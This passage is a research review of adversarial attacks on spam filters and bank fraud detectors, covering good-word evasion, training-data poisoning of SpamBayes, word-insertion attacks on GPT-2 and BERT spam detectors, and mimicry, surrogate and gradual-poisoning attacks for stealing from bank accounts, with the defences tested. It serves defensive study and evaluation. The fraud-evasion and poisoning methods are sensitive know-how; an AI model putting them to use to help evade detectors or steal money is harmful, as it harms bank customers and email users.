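The SpamBayes result may not hold for other spam, since Wittel and Wu built every version from the same message. Their messages also had minimal headers, and critics objected that most Bayesian filters rely heavily on headers. The minimal headers might help explain why random words worked against SpamBayes but failed against POPFile, although Wittel and Wu suggest differences in the training mail or in how the filters compute scores. Adding the original advertisement to SpamBayes's training data helped only a little, and the filter still labelled 735 of the 1,000 versions with 100 common words as legitimate.

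### Half a million Hotmail messages

Lowd and Meek's 2005 study of good word attacks used far more mail and two filters shared by many users. As in the Hotmail test described earlier, they trained naive Bayes and maximum entropy filters on 500,000 labelled messages and let each block 10% of legitimate mail. Naive Bayes derives its weights from word frequencies, while maximum entropy training fits the weights that best predict the labels. They tested the filters on 10,000 later messages to other users.

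Lowd and Meek concede that a 10% false positive rate may sound excessive, but attribute part of it to users mislabelling messages. When they briefly tried a more lenient cutoff, with a 5% false positive rate, both filters were easier to attack. At the 10% rate, the maximum entropy filter missed 31% less spam than naive Bayes.

To compare the filters, they rescaled the weights so that the median blocked spam message scored exactly 1 above the cutoff. A word with a weight of −0.01 then closes 1% of that gap, and a list of words whose weights add up to −1 gets half of the blocked spam through:

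words needed = 1 / (average reduction in score per added word)

Adding random dictionary words without feedback from the filter raised a message's spam score on average. Adding 132 of them would have moved the median blocked message from 1 above the naive Bayes cutoff to 2 above it. By 2004 most email was spam, and many spammers were already padding their messages with random words. The filters had been trained on those messages, so a random word was more likely to indicate spam than legitimate mail.

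Adding words that are frequent in ordinary English lowered the score, but a spammer would have needed between 845 and 2,110 of them, depending on the filter and the source of the words. The best passive method was to pick words that are frequent in ordinary text but rare in spam. Lowd and Meek found these words by comparing a public spam archive with four sources of ordinary English, including Reuters news articles from 1987 and Usenet discussions from 1992. With the best list for each filter, a spammer would have needed 112 words against naive Bayes and 149 against maximum entropy.

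With the Reuters list, a spammer needed 112 words against naive Bayes but 735 against maximum entropy. With the Usenet list, the counts were 257 against naive Bayes and 149 against maximum entropy. A spammer without feedback wouldn't know which list to use, and would need luck to pick the one that required only 112 or 149 words.

When the simulated attacker can test messages against the filter, it first changes one word at a time until the filter's answer flips, as in the formal search described earlier. This leaves a message that only just counts as spam. Any dictionary word that gets this message through when added is a good word. The faster attack stops after finding enough good words. The slower one also ranks them by adding a spammy word to the borderline message and checking which good words outweigh it.

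| Attack | Naive Bayes: words needed | Naive Bayes: test messages | Maximum entropy: words needed | Maximum entropy: test messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback, best list | 112 | 0 | 149 | 0 |
| Feedback, first good words found | 59 | 3,083 | 20 | 4,262 |
| Feedback, strongest good words | 29 | 61,982 | 9 | 68,987 |

The faster attack needs less than half of the 10,000 test messages that Lowd and Meek thought might be too many against a small filter. Finding the strongest words takes 16 to 20 times as many tests but roughly halves the number of words the spammer has to add. That could be worthwhile for a spammer who sends millions of messages and doesn't want to bury the advertisement.

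### Why the more accurate filter was easier to attack

With feedback from the filter, spammers needed only about a third as many added words to get past maximum entropy as to get past naive Bayes, even though maximum entropy was better at catching ordinary spam. This is because its strongest good word had a weight of −0.63, compared with −0.13 in naive Bayes, although the average good word had almost the same weight in both filters (−0.023 and −0.024). A spammer therefore needs at least eight words to bring a message's score down to the threshold in naive Bayes, but might need only two in maximum entropy.

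A spammer who can test the whole dictionary will find these few extreme words, which a guessing spammer rarely finds. Without feedback, naive Bayes was somewhat easier to attack overall, probably because it weights words much as the passive attacker picks them, by comparing how often they occur in each kind of text.

Lowd and Meek trained a second maximum entropy filter with a stronger penalty on large weights to make it harder to attack. Attackers then needed 60% to 100% more words and up to three times as many tests, but the filter was still easier to attack than naive Bayes. Lowd and Meek expected that an even stronger penalty would help further but make the filter less accurate on ordinary mail.

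### Cutting off or blurring the feedback

An operator might try to withhold feedback, since it makes such a difference. Graham-Cumming considers this trivial because the operator only has to block remote images and send no error messages or notices of failed delivery. This works against a spammer who sees only what comes back from other people's inboxes. But a spammer who opens an account behind the same filter can see which folder the test messages land in. The remedy therefore suits a small company's mail server better than a public service like Hotmail.

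An operator could also make the filter's answers unreliable. Lowd and Meek accept that this would defeat the algorithms they tested, but argue that the attacker could compensate by sending more test messages. Suppose the filter gives the wrong answer 20% of the time, independently for each message. An attacker who sends every test nine times and takes the majority answer is wrong only about 2% of the time. For the faster attack on the maximum entropy filter, this raises the number of test messages from about 4,300 to about 38,000. The filter would also misclassify a fifth of everyone's real mail.

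The operator could limit the damage by adding errors only near the cutoff. Lowd and Meek object that an attacker could then infer from inconsistent answers that a message is close to the cutoff, which would help the attacker. The errors would also still make the filter worse for its users. Lowd and Meek did not test these arguments in an experiment.

### Retraining

Lowd and Meek tested frequent retraining, the remedy they recommend. They took spam from a set of 5,000 messages and added good words one at a time, chosen at random from a list of 1,000, until each message passed. If a message hadn't passed after 100 words, they used the original. They added these messages to the training data, duplicating them so that the 500,000 older messages wouldn't outweigh them. They then modified another 5,000 messages in the same way. The table shows how much less spam each filter blocked under attack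 than before any attack.

| Filter and word list | Loss before retraining | Loss after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes, first good words found | 62.5% | none |
| Naive Bayes, strongest good words | 87.2% | none |
| Maximum entropy, first good words found | 99.8% | none |
| Maximum entropy, strongest good words | 99.9% | 0.15% |

Retraining removed almost all of the attack's effect, and in three of the four cases the filter blocked slightly more spam than before the attack. But the attack after retraining used the same word lists that the filter had just learned from, and Lowd and Meek chose the number of duplicates that gave the best results on the test data. They also didn't let the attacker search again for words that worked on the retrained filter, though the faster search takes only a few thousand test messages. They "assume (and hope!)" that operators can retrain faster than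 spammers can find new lists.

A later paper, *A Multiple Instance Learning Strategy for Combating Good Word Attacks* (Jorgensen, Zhou and Inge, 2008), supports this caution. Jorgensen and colleagues added 10 good words to half of the spam in their training data and up to 500 to half of the spam in their test data. Under the heaviest attack, a logistic regression filter caught about a third more spam than it had without the altered training messages. Once the training spam had 30 or more added good words, adding good words to the test spam began to make filters more likely to catch it. But the training and test words came from the same list of 1,000, and Jorgensen and colleagues stress that retraining works only if spammers reuse their words. In Dalvi and colleagues' repeated game, the simulated spammers instead kept switching to whichever words had become innocent again.

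The experiments show that retraining makes an old word list useless, but not how much spam gets through while the spammer finds a new one.

### Poisoning SpamBayes

Retraining also exposes the filter to the poisoning described earlier. Graham-Cumming reports an early example from 2004, in which Stern, Mason and Shepherd added common English words to spam that a filter trained on. The share of blocked messages that were spam fell from 84% to 67% in one test and from 94% to 84% in another.

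In 2008, Nelson and colleagues measured how few messages such an attack on SpamBayes needs. They started with 10,000 training messages, half of them spam, and added 101 attack emails, about 1% of the total. Each attack email contained 90,000 words common in Usenet discussions and was labeled as spam for training. SpamBayes then misclassified 36% of legitimate messages. Attack emails built from a standard English dictionary did less damage, because the dictionary lacks the slang and misspellings of real email.

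The figure of 1% understates the size of the attack. When the attack emails made up 2% of the messages, they contained 6.4 times as many words as all the original mail, so an operator who watched the volume of text instead of the number of messages would have noticed the attack.

Nelson and colleagues also tested a focused attack, which aims to block one particular email, such as a competitor's bid for a contract. An attacker who guessed 30% of the words in the target email and sent 300 attack emails changed the target's label in 60% of cases. They tried this on only 20 target emails, so the percentage is rough.

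Poisoning a filter so that it lets spam through seems much harder. Graham-Cumming tried to dilute the weight of every spam word in a different filter by sending it messages that each contained a single nonsense word. He needed 341,700 of these messages to get 101 of 3,417 spam messages through. The filter trained on its own decisions, which an operator can avoid.

### Moving the cutoffs after an attack

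Poisoning raises the scores of both legitimate mail and spam, so Nelson and colleagues hoped to rescue the filter by moving its cutoffs. If every score rises but the order of the messages stays the same, new cutoffs should separate them as well as the old ones did. Their defence trains the filter on half of the available mail and uses the other half to choose the cutoffs. For each possible cutoff t, it calculates:

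g(t) = (spam scoring below t) / (spam scoring below t + legitimate mail scoring above t)

g is the share of spam among the messages on the wrong side of the threshold t. It is low when t is low, because little spam scores below t and a lot of legitimate mail scores above it. The defence sets the lower edge of the "unsure" band where g is 0.05 and the upper edge where g is 0.95. A second version uses 0.10 and 0.90, which makes the band narrower.

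With the new cutoffs, SpamBayes no longer labelled any legitimate mail as spam, and labelled only a moderate amount "unsure". But it also labelled almost all spam "unsure", even when attack emails made up only 1% of the training data. The attack had mixed up the order of the messages as well as raising their scores, so no pair of cutoffs could cleanly separate spam from legitimate mail.

The filter had practically stopped working for users whose email program leaves "unsure" messages in the inbox. Users whose program puts them in a separate folder would have to search through nearly all their spam to find the legitimate messages there. The defence would look perfect if measured only by how much legitimate mail was labelled as spam, because the filter's errors were now messages labelled "unsure".

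Nelson and colleagues had more success with a defence that checks each message before the filter learns from it. The defence trains small filters with and without the message and counts how many legitimate messages in a 50-message test set each filter classifies correctly. Each dictionary-style attack email reduced that count by at least 6.8 on average, while no ordinary spam message reduced it by more than 4.4. A cutoff between those values caught every attack email without rejecting any of the 120 ordinary spam messages tested.

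This defence also relies on a score threshold, so an attacker might be able to game it by putting fewer words in each email and sending more emails. Nelson and colleagues didn't test that, but they found that the defence failed against the focused attack, because an email aimed at one future message does little harm to the filter's accuracy on the test set.

### Judging the parts of a message separately

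Retraining a filter or changing its cutoff doesn't fix the basic weakness of a summed score, which is that legitimate words can cancel out spammy ones. Jorgensen and colleagues tried to prevent this by splitting each message into parts and blocking the message if any part looks like spam. The simplest version cuts the message in half. Another sorts the words into spammy, neutral and legitimate groups, so that adding legitimate words doesn't change the spammy group.

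The researchers trained each filter on older mail and tested it on newer mail, using 36,674 emails from TREC 2006, a public research collection. In the first attack, they added 500 good words to half of the spam and set each filter's cutoff so that 90% of blocked messages were really spam. In the second, the attacker knew exactly which words the filter used and added all the good ones to every spam message.

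| Filter | Spam caught, no attack | Spam caught, 500 words added to half of it | Spam caught, attacker knows the filter's words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 98.4% | 50.0% | 5.5% |
| Support vector machine | 98.4% | 53.1% | 3.4% |
| Logistic regression | 98.6% | 56.7% | 5.7% |
| Message cut in half | 97.2% | 67.3% | 41.6% |
| Words sorted into groups | 96.3% | 92.7% | 74.3% |

Only half of the spam in the first attack carried good words, so a filter that caught 50% of the spam did about as badly as one that missed every altered message. Sorting the words into groups prevented most of this loss and lowered the share of ordinary spam caught by only about two percentage points. Cutting the message in half worked less well. Jorgensen and colleagues found that a spammer could defeat it by scattering the good words throughout the text, which reduced the share of spam caught from 67.3% to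 50.6%.

When the attacker knew which words the filter relied on, even the best version missed a quarter of the spam, and 23% of the mail it blocked was legitimate. Jorgensen and colleagues considered all the filters defeated for practical purposes, though they think no real spammer would know that much.

### Ignoring good words altogether

A stricter solution is to make sure that no word can ever lower the score. Fleshman, Raff and colleagues (2018), in *Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks*, did this by forbidding negative weights. Their filter blocks a message if

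w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ ≥ |b|, with every weight w at least 0

where x is 1 if the message contains the word and 0 if it doesn't, and |b| is the cutoff. Words typical of legitimate mail still help to set the cutoff during training, but their own weights end up at zero. Adding words to a message can then only raise its score or leave it unchanged, so good word attacks become impossible, even for an attacker who knows every weight.

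In this study, such an attacker could get every spam message past an ordinary filter trained on the TREC 2006 collection by adding seven words, and past one trained on the 2007 collection by adding four. But forbidding negative weights lowered accuracy when there was no attack, from 96.5% to 82.6% on the 2006 mail and from 99.7% to 93.6% on the 2007 mail. On the 2006 mail, the new filter missed 18% of spam, while the ordinary one missed less than 1%. Legitimate messages made up about 9% of what the new filter blocked, up from less than 3%.

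Jorgensen and colleagues found the same trade-off ten years earlier. When they discarded the neutral and legitimate words from each message, good words no longer had any effect. But this also removed evidence that is useful when nobody is faking it, and the filter never caught more than 75.7% of spam.

The trade is worth making only if enough spam carries good words. Suppose every altered message gets past the ordinary filter, and the added words never help a message past the non-negative one. The non-negative filter then catches more spam than the ordinary one once spammers alter more than about 17% of their messages on the 2006 mail, or about 6% on the 2007 mail. Counting the extra legitimate mail that the non-negative filter blocks would raise both figures. Fleshman and colleagues suggest running both kinds of model and switching to the non-negative one when there are signs of an attack.

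Fleshman and colleagues also claim a better result than Jorgensen and colleagues against the attacker who knew the filter's words, catching 82.0% of spam in the 2006 mail instead of 74.3%. Part of the improvement may come from the size of their filter, which used 10,000 words, while the earlier one used only 500 features. Their guarantee covers only added words, so a spammer can still remove or disguise the words that identify a message as spam. They accept this limit but argue that removing or disguising words at least takes the spammer more work.

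### Neural detectors in 2025

In a neural network, a word's effect can depend on the words around it, so a list of good words might no longer work. Tang and Li (2025), in *An Investigation of Large Language Models and Their Vulnerabilities in Spam Detection*, tested this on GPT-2 and BERT, which are small language models by current standards. They trained both to detect spam in emails from the energy company Enron. Then they built a simpler surrogate filter and used it to find 11 words likely to make spam look legitimate, many of them names from Enron's business. They added these words to spam either as a list or in a made-up sentence. The table shows how much spam the fully trained detectors let through.

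| Position of the added words | GPT-2, list | GPT-2, sentence | BERT, list | BERT, sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 0.9% | 0.9% | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| Beginning | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| After first sentence | 32.8% | 49.8% | 34.5% | 37.7% |
| After second sentence | 25.0% | 23.4% | 16.9% | 23.2% |
| After third sentence | 10.2% | 11.3% | 13.1% | 5.0% |
| End | 5.4% | 2.1% | 2.8% | 3.6% |

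Eleven words from a surrogate were enough to defeat both detectors completely, but only when placed at the beginning of the message. Results were similar on a second collection, from a linguistics mailing list. Tang and Li attribute the effect of position to the way language models use earlier text to interpret later text. They add that putting the words first has a drawback for the spammer, since readers would see the nonsense before the advertisement.

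A simpler possible explanation is that the added words pushed most or all of the spam past the part of the message that the detectors read. Both detectors read only the first 32 tokens (words or parts of words), and unusual names often split into several tokens. The limit could also explain why words at the end of a longer message did so little, since the detectors would not have read them. Adding neutral words of the same length would have shown how much of the effect came from the choice of words, but Tang and Li report no such test.

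Jorgensen and colleagues had found that a length cutoff could help a filter withstand attack. They tested a compression-based filter that read only the first 2,500 bytes of each message, and it held up fairly well because it didn't read some of the good words at the end. When they let it read 10,000 bytes, the share of spam it caught under attack fell to 62.7%.

Tang and Li also describe a "data poisoning" attack, but they only train a detector on one collection and test it on another, without planting misleading examples. GPT-2's accuracy on the Enron mail fell from 98.8% to 78.3% when they trained it on the linguistics list instead. This shows that detectors perform poorly on unfamiliar mail, even without an adversary.

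In *A Comprehensive Analysis of Adversarial Attacks against Spam Filters*, Hotoğlu, Sen and Can (2025) changed the words already in a message. They trained six neural detectors on Enron mail and used the scores of one, an LSTM (a network that reads text in sequence), to find the words that mattered most. They then replaced those words with a placeholder the detectors didn't recognise, deleted them, or swapped them for synonyms. The table shows the accuracy of four of the detectors.

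| Detector | No attack | Words replaced by placeholder | Words deleted | Synonyms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 98.6% | 55.4% | 65.4% | 96.3% |
| LSTM with attention | 99.1% | 76.3% | 80.5% | 97.4% |
| Fully connected network | 98.4% | 81.1% | 79.6% | 96.8% |
| Convolutional network | 98.9% | 88.8% | 77.6% | 97.1% |

About half of the test messages were spam, so an accuracy of 55.4% is little better than random guessing. The LSTM fared worst, which makes sense because the attack used its scores. The attack on the other detectors also used the LSTM's scores, as a surrogate for theirs, and those detectors did better. Hotoğlu and colleagues also report a large drop for DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, even though the attack didn't use its scores.

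The changes that reduced accuracy most would also make the spam less effective, since a message without its most telling words may no longer sell anything. The accuracy figures don't account for this. Replacing words with synonyms keeps the meaning, but it reduced accuracy by only about two percentage points, partly because many of the chosen words had no synonym. The attack also altered legitimate messages, which a spammer couldn't do, so the figures don't translate directly into the amount of spam delivered.

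These results matched the older experiments in part. Detectors with accuracies near 99% still failed against a few well-chosen changes, and an attack was stronger with scores from the target itself than with scores from a surrogate. But the position of the added words mattered a great deal in Tang and Li's test, whereas a filter that adds up word weights gives the same score wherever the words appear. Good words may still be able to outweigh an advertisement, or they may only have pushed it out of the text the detectors read. This will remain unclear until somebody repeats the test on detectors that read the whole message.

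## Experiments on fraud detectors

A spam filter can score a message by its words alone, but a bank's fraud detector gets less information from a single payment. Sending €3,000 to a new recipient is routine for one customer and alarming for another, so the detector compares each payment with the customer's earlier ones. In three studies published between 2018 and 2023, researchers at the Politecnico di Milano and their collaborators used bank transfers from Italy to test how well thieves could evade such detectors.

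### Scores built from a customer's history

*Evasion Attacks against Banking Fraud Detection Systems* (Carminati, Santini and colleagues, 2020) describes how a fraud detector scores a payment. The bank receives a raw transaction, mainly an amount, a time, the recipient's account number and the sender's IP address. It computes aggregates, such as the number, total and average of the customer's payments over the last hour, day, 7 days and 30 days. It does the same for payments to one recipient or from one IP address, and notes whether the recipient is new. The detector scores these aggregates along with the amount.

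A thief who has taken over an account can freely choose only the amount and time of a payment. The money has to go to an account the thief can collect from, and the customer has almost certainly never paid that account before. Most of the detector's other features depend on what the customer did in the past.

Each payment also changes the score of the next one. Suppose a customer has made three payments in the last seven days, totalling €600. A thief sends €500, which raises the 7-day total to €1,100 and the count to four. A second €500 payment an hour later raises the total to €1,600 and the count to five, so the detector may flag it even though it passed the first. Splitting €500 into two payments of €250 makes each payment smaller, but the total is the same and the count is higher. The thief can wait for old payments to drop out of the 7-day window, but the customer may notice the theft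 in the meantime.

Aggregates also defeat the standard attack algorithms, which researchers developed mostly for images. These algorithms change a detector's inputs until its decision changes. For a payment, the result is a set of aggregates that may be impossible to produce with real payments. For example, a customer's one-day total can't be larger than their seven-day total.

Carminati and colleagues tested three such algorithms anyway, assuming an insider who could write aggregates directly into the bank's system. Two of the algorithms evaded the neural network they targeted more than 98% of the time. But only 16% of the resulting frauds also evaded a random forest, a detector that combines the votes of many decision trees, even though both models were trained on the same data.

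*Fraud Detection Under Siege* (Paladini, Monti and colleagues, 2023) reports that in 2021 Cartella and colleagues adapted attacks on image classifiers to tables of transaction data by ruling out changes to fields that an attacker can't edit. Cartella's group also measured how far each altered transaction was from the original, because a payment that fools the detector might still look odd to a human reviewer. Paladini, Monti and colleagues instead started from payments that a thief could make in practice.

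### Hiding below a customer's own thresholds

Carminati, Polino and colleagues (2018), in *Security Evaluation of a Banking Fraud Analysis System*, attacked Banksealer, a system that ranks payments for a bank's analysts to review. Banksealer keeps a profile of each customer and calculates a payment's risk as follows:

risk = amount × Σᵢ wᵢ log(1/fᵢ)

Here wᵢ is the weight of feature i, and fᵢ reflects how common the feature's value is among the customer's past payments, scaled so that the most common value has fᵢ = 1. The most common value adds nothing to the sum, and a value one tenth as common adds 2.3 times the feature's weight, using natural logarithms. Because the formula multiplies the sum by the payment amount, stealing more in one payment usually moves it up the ranking.

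Banksealer also tracks each customer's total spending, payments per day and payments per month. It sets a threshold for each at the customer's average plus one standard deviation, a measure of how much the figure usually varies. A thief can therefore take more from customers with erratic spending without crossing the spending threshold. If a customer spends €2,000 in an average month, with a standard deviation of €600, the threshold is €2,600, and a thief can take €600 in an average month without crossing it. If the standard deviation is €100, the thief can take only €100.

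The simulated thief knows how Banksealer works and has used malware to copy the customer's payment history. An optimisation program then chooses the amount and time of each fraud to maximise the money stolen while keeping the predicted risk low and all three totals under their thresholds. Carminati and colleagues call this a mimicry attack because the frauds imitate the customer's habits.

They tested it on a dataset of 718,927 transfers by 92,653 customers, using seven months to build the profiles and one month for the attack. In two versions of the attack, the thief made only about 100 fraudulent payments, aiming for the lower half of the risk ranking in one and the lower three quarters in the other. The table shows how many of these frauds the analysts would have found. The first figure in each cell covers customers with enough history for a reliable profile, and the second also includes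 customers with few past payments.

| Payments reviewed | Aimed at lower half | Aimed at lower three quarters |
|---|---|---|
| Riskiest 1% | 19% / 5% | 20% / 8% |
| Riskiest 5% | 100% / 30% | 100% / 43% |
| Riskiest 11% | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% |

The bank's analysts could review between 1% and 5% of payments. Among customers with a reliable profile, the bank found anywhere from a fifth of the frauds to all of them, depending on how many analysts it had. But reviewing more payments is expensive, and when analysts checked the riskiest 5%, at least nine in ten were legitimate.

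The frauds ranked much higher than the thief intended. The thief aimed for the lower half or lower three quarters of the ranking, but for customers with a reliable profile, all the frauds ranked in the top 5%. One possible reason is that the thief's copy of the profiles relied on less data than Banksealer's.

In two other versions, the thief made all of the roughly 10,000 fraudulent payments that the program had generated. The riskiest 1% of payments then contained only 3% to 4% of the frauds, mostly because 1% was too few payments to hold more. For customers with a reliable profile, 82% to 90% of the payments in that group were fraudulent. If analysts had reviewed as many payments as there were frauds, they would have caught 85% to 88% of the frauds. The study's headline detection rates of 70% to 80% seem to reflect these larger attacks. But analysts would have to review about 10,000 payments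 to reach those rates, and 5% of the month's payments was only about 3,000.

The study also compared Banksealer's individual profiles with a single profile for the whole bank. For series of small frauds sent to Italian accounts, individual profiles put 35% to 41% on the review list, compared with 7% to 17% for the single profile. A single profile also makes the thief's work easier, because the thief can calculate its thresholds once and use them on every customer instead of starting again for each victim.

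In 2018, Carminati and colleagues knew of no banking malware that used such techniques. They expected some to appear once enough banks had good enough detectors to make the investment worthwhile.

### Trying out payments on a surrogate

The 2020 study used a surrogate model instead of the optimisation program. The thief trains a random forest on old bank data to serve as the surrogate, generates possible payments, combines each with the victim's history and sends only those that the surrogate classifies as legitimate. The attack is passive because the thief doesn't use the bank's responses.

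Carminati and colleagues had two datasets from the same banking group, one with 548,833 transactions from 2012–2013 and one with 470,801 from 2014–2015. Neither contained any known fraud, so they added synthetic frauds, about 1% of the total, based on advice from bank staff. They trained six detectors on the newer data and attacked them with payments in February 2015. Each detector flagged the 1% of payments it scored as most suspicious, about as many as the bank's staff could check.

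In the basic version of the attack, the thief knew nothing about the detector and trained the surrogate on the older dataset. The table compares a plan to steal 20 payments of €2,500 from each of 80 victims with one to steal 5 payments of €15,000 from each of 320. The evasion rate is the share of a victim's fraudulent payments that got through, averaged over victims. An attack on a victim counts as detected if the detector flagged at least one payment from that victim.

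| Detector | €2,500 payments: evasion rate | Attacks detected | Money taken | €15,000 payments: evasion rate | Attacks detected | Money taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 63% | 93% | €0.65m | 62% | 68% | €8.1m |
| Neural network | 85% | 44% | €1.6m | 88% | 22% | €14.0m |
| XGBoost | 80% | 69% | €1.3m | 87% | 26% | €13.4m |
| Logistic regression | 100% | 0% | €2.3m | 98% | 5% | €16.2m |
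| Active learning | 54% | 100% | €0.34m | 84% | 36% | €11.8m |
| Banksealer | 95% | 6% | €2.1m | 75% | 26% | €11.7m |

XGBoost, like a random forest, combines many decision trees. The active learning detector learns from analysts' feedback and pairs a random forest with a system that looks for unusual payments. The study's summary gives evasion rates of 60% to 100%, but some rates in its detailed results are as low as 45%.

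The larger payments brought in more money partly because the thief tried to steal €24 million in total instead of €4 million. But they also brought in a larger share of the planned sum. Against the random forest, that share was 34%, compared with 16% for the smaller payments.

A high evasion rate may be due to a weak detector rather than a clever attack. On ordinary synthetic frauds, with no attempt at evasion, logistic regression missed 54% and Banksealer missed 88%. Banksealer used settings left by the bank's analysts, which mainly treated foreign transactions as suspicious. The random forest is a better test of an attack because it missed only 4% of ordinary frauds.

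The evasion rate can also overstate how many payments got through. In the plan with €2,500 payments, the surrogate approved 58.5% of the 1,600 planned frauds, so the thief sent about 936. The thief took €650,507 from the customers guarded by the random forest, which equals about 260 payments, or 28% of those sent. The evasion rate was higher, at 63%, because it gives each victim equal weight, however many payments the thief tried. So a smaller share of payments got through for victims with many attempts. This would be expected if each payment makes the next look more suspicious, though differences between customers could have the same effect.

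The random forest was the most accurate of these detectors on ordinary frauds and one of the two hardest to evade. Of Lowd and Meek's two spam filters, the more accurate one was easier to attack, but only for a spammer with feedback, which the thief in the 2020 study didn't have.

### What inside knowledge was worth

Carminati and colleagues repeated the attack with three better-informed thieves. One had the detector's training data, another knew which aggregates it used, and a third knew everything about the detector and could run an exact copy. The table shows the results for the plan with €15,000 payments.

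| What the thief knew | Random forest | Neural network | Active learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the detector | 62%, €8.1m | 88%, €14.0m | 84%, €11.8m |
| Its training data | 59%, €6.3m | 87%, €11.6m | 78%, €8.7m |
| Its aggregates | 65%, €8.3m | 93%, €14.6m | 90%, €11.8m |
| Everything | 100%, €7.7m | 100%, €18.2m | 100%, €6.6m |

Partial knowledge made little difference, and having the training data even lowered the evasion rate slightly. A likely reason is that even the least-informed thief had a surrogate trained on older transfers at the same bank and a month of each victim's payments. This was probably enough to learn what normal spending looks like. The remaining errors came from cases that the surrogate and the real detector classified differently, and only an exact copy of the detector removes all of these. Even with better information, the thief could change only amounts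 and times.

Carminati and colleagues did not test a thief who knew both the training data and the aggregates but not the type of detector. They also had no data from a second bank, so they could not test how well a surrogate trained on one bank's customers would work at another.

The thief with full knowledge of the detector went undetected but did not always take more money. Against the random forest, this thief took less than the one who knew nothing about it. To avoid being flagged even once, the fully informed thief sent only about a third of the planned payments. The other thief sent more than two thirds and kept the money from every payment that passed, even if the detector flagged another payment from the same account.

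### If the bank freezes the account

That last assumption favours the thief, because a bank that detects one fraud can freeze the account before the next. A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose a thief wants to send n payments from one account, each with the same chance e of passing. Without freezing, n × e payments get through on average. If the bank freezes the account at the first flagged payment, the average is:

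payments through = e × (1 − eⁿ) / (1 − e)

With twelve planned payments, the results are:

| Chance that a payment passes | Payments through, no freezing | Payments through, with freezing |
|---|---|---|
| 63% | 7.6 | 1.7 |
| 85% | 10.2 | 4.9 |
| 98% | 11.8 | 10.5 |

Freezing cuts the amount the thief steals by more than three quarters if the detector catches 37% of payments, but by only about a tenth if it catches 2%. The 2020 study therefore probably understates how much better a good detector is than a poor one, at least at a bank that reacts quickly.

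Some customers' accounts were probably much easier to rob than others, but the calculation treats them all alike. About 68% of the thief's €2,500 payments got past the neural network. If every payment had had that same chance, a series of twelve would have escaped detection only about 1% of the time, yet 56% of the attacks escaped. The series varied in length, which also explains part of the gap. A thief who could identify the easier accounts in advance would do better than these results suggest, because the study chose its victims at random.

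Freezing an account after one flagged payment also makes it hard for a thief to learn by probing the detector, because each failed test means finding a new victim. A spammer loses almost nothing when a filter rejects a test message.

### What a real thief would need

The simulated thieves need access to each victim's account and payment history. This is realistic, because anyone who steals a customer's login and one-time password can read past payments in the banking app. One month of history was enough for the attack, and customers the study considered active made a median of 11 payments in a month.

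Bank data for training the surrogate is harder to get. Carminati and colleagues consider this a serious obstacle because banks guard their data carefully. They also note that a thief facing the random forest would be detected in at least 68% of attacks in the basic version, and could then be prosecuted. The money taken in the study isn't the thief's profit, because it doesn't account for the risk of prosecution or the cost of finding new victims.

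Another weakness is that the detectors learned from synthetic frauds that the researchers had generated. A bank with years of confirmed frauds could train a better detector and update it regularly, and Carminati and colleagues accept that their results may underestimate real systems. But real thieves might use tricks that neither the researchers nor the bank's experts thought of.

### Teaching the detector to accept larger thefts

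Regular retraining makes a fraud detector vulnerable to poisoning. If a fraud passes unnoticed, the bank stores it as a legitimate payment and later trains the detector on it. Paladini and colleagues tested whether a thief could use this to steal larger and larger sums.

The thief begins with payments that fit the victim's habits. If they pass, the thief waits for the detector to retrain, which happens every one or two weeks, and then tries larger amounts. A cautious thief raises the amounts slowly and a greedy one quickly. As in the 2020 study, the thief first tests each payment on a surrogate, which rejected about nine out of ten. This time, the bank freezes a victim's account as soon as the detector flags a fraud, so the thief gets feedback from the bank but loses a victim with each failure.

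Each simulated attack lasted two months and targeted 30 customers. The researchers again used mostly synthetic frauds, along with a set of 627 transfers that included real frauds. A thief who knew nothing about the detector stole between €41,995 and €349,876 on average, depending on the detector and the thief's strategy. The bank eventually froze between 54% and 91% of the victims' accounts, but the thief kept taking more from the others. Against the support vector machine, which separates frauds from legitimate payments with a flat boundary, the greedy thief's weekly takings roughly doubled each week on average.

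A thief with full knowledge of the detector was never caught and stole up to €1,029,231. Knowing only the aggregates and the retraining schedule brought no consistent benefit, as in the 2020 study.

Paladini and colleagues showed that small thefts can help larger ones succeed later, but it is unclear how much of the growth came from poisoning the detector. An accepted fraud also becomes part of the customer's history, so it raises the averages against which the bank compares the next payment, even if the detector never retrains. The researchers found no substantial difference between retraining every week and every two weeks, and they did not run the attack on a detector that stayed fixed.

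This kind of poisoning needs far fewer items than Graham-Cumming's attempt to get spam past a filter, because the thief only needs the bank to accept unusual payments from a few particular customers.

### Training on imitation frauds

Paladini and colleagues also tested a defence that uses the features a thief can't easily imitate. The bank takes real payments and keeps the amount and time, but changes details such as the recipient and the internet address. In one example, a €3,100 transfer to an Italian account becomes a €3,100 transfer to a Spanish one, made over a different connection. The bank runs these imitation frauds through its detector, adds a fraud label to those the detector misses, and retrains the detector.

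The table shows the results against a greedy thief who knew nothing about the detector. The false positive rates are for the detectors without the defence, on ordinary payments.

| Detector | False positive rate | Victims' accounts frozen: before / after defence | Money taken: before / after defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active learning | 9.4% | 84% / 90% | €62,549 / €54,517 |
| Random forest | 7.3% | 91% / 98% | €65,107 / €4,330 |
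| Logistic regression | 4.9% | 70% / 92% | €238,913 / €36,243 |
| XGBoost | 5.0% | 71% / 100% | €264,530 / €0 |
| Neural network | 4.6% | 60% / 76% | €273,443 / €151,071 |
| Support vector machine | 4.4% | 57% / 96% | €349,876 / €30,637 |

Before the defence, the two detectors that lost the least money also had the highest false positive rates, so some of their resistance may come from a stricter cutoff. A stricter cutoff can't fully explain the resistance of the random forest, which also did well in the 2020 study, where every detector flagged the same share of payments.

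The defence worked best with XGBoost, where it stopped the greedy thief completely. It barely helped the active learning detector, and increased that detector's losses to a cautious thief by 32%. The defence was better at stopping the first thefts than later ones. With the support vector machine, the greedy thief got past the detector with far fewer victims, but the average weekly growth in the thief's takings rose from 105% to 204%.

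False positives increased by 13% to 83%, depending on the detector. At a bank with 100,000 legitimate payments and a false positive rate of 5%, an 83% increase would mean about 4,150 more false alarms. Even before the defence, 79% to 88% of the payments these detectors flagged were legitimate. If the bank froze an account after every alarm, most of the affected customers would not be victims of fraud. The simulation includes the money that freezing saves, but not the cost of locking out these customers.

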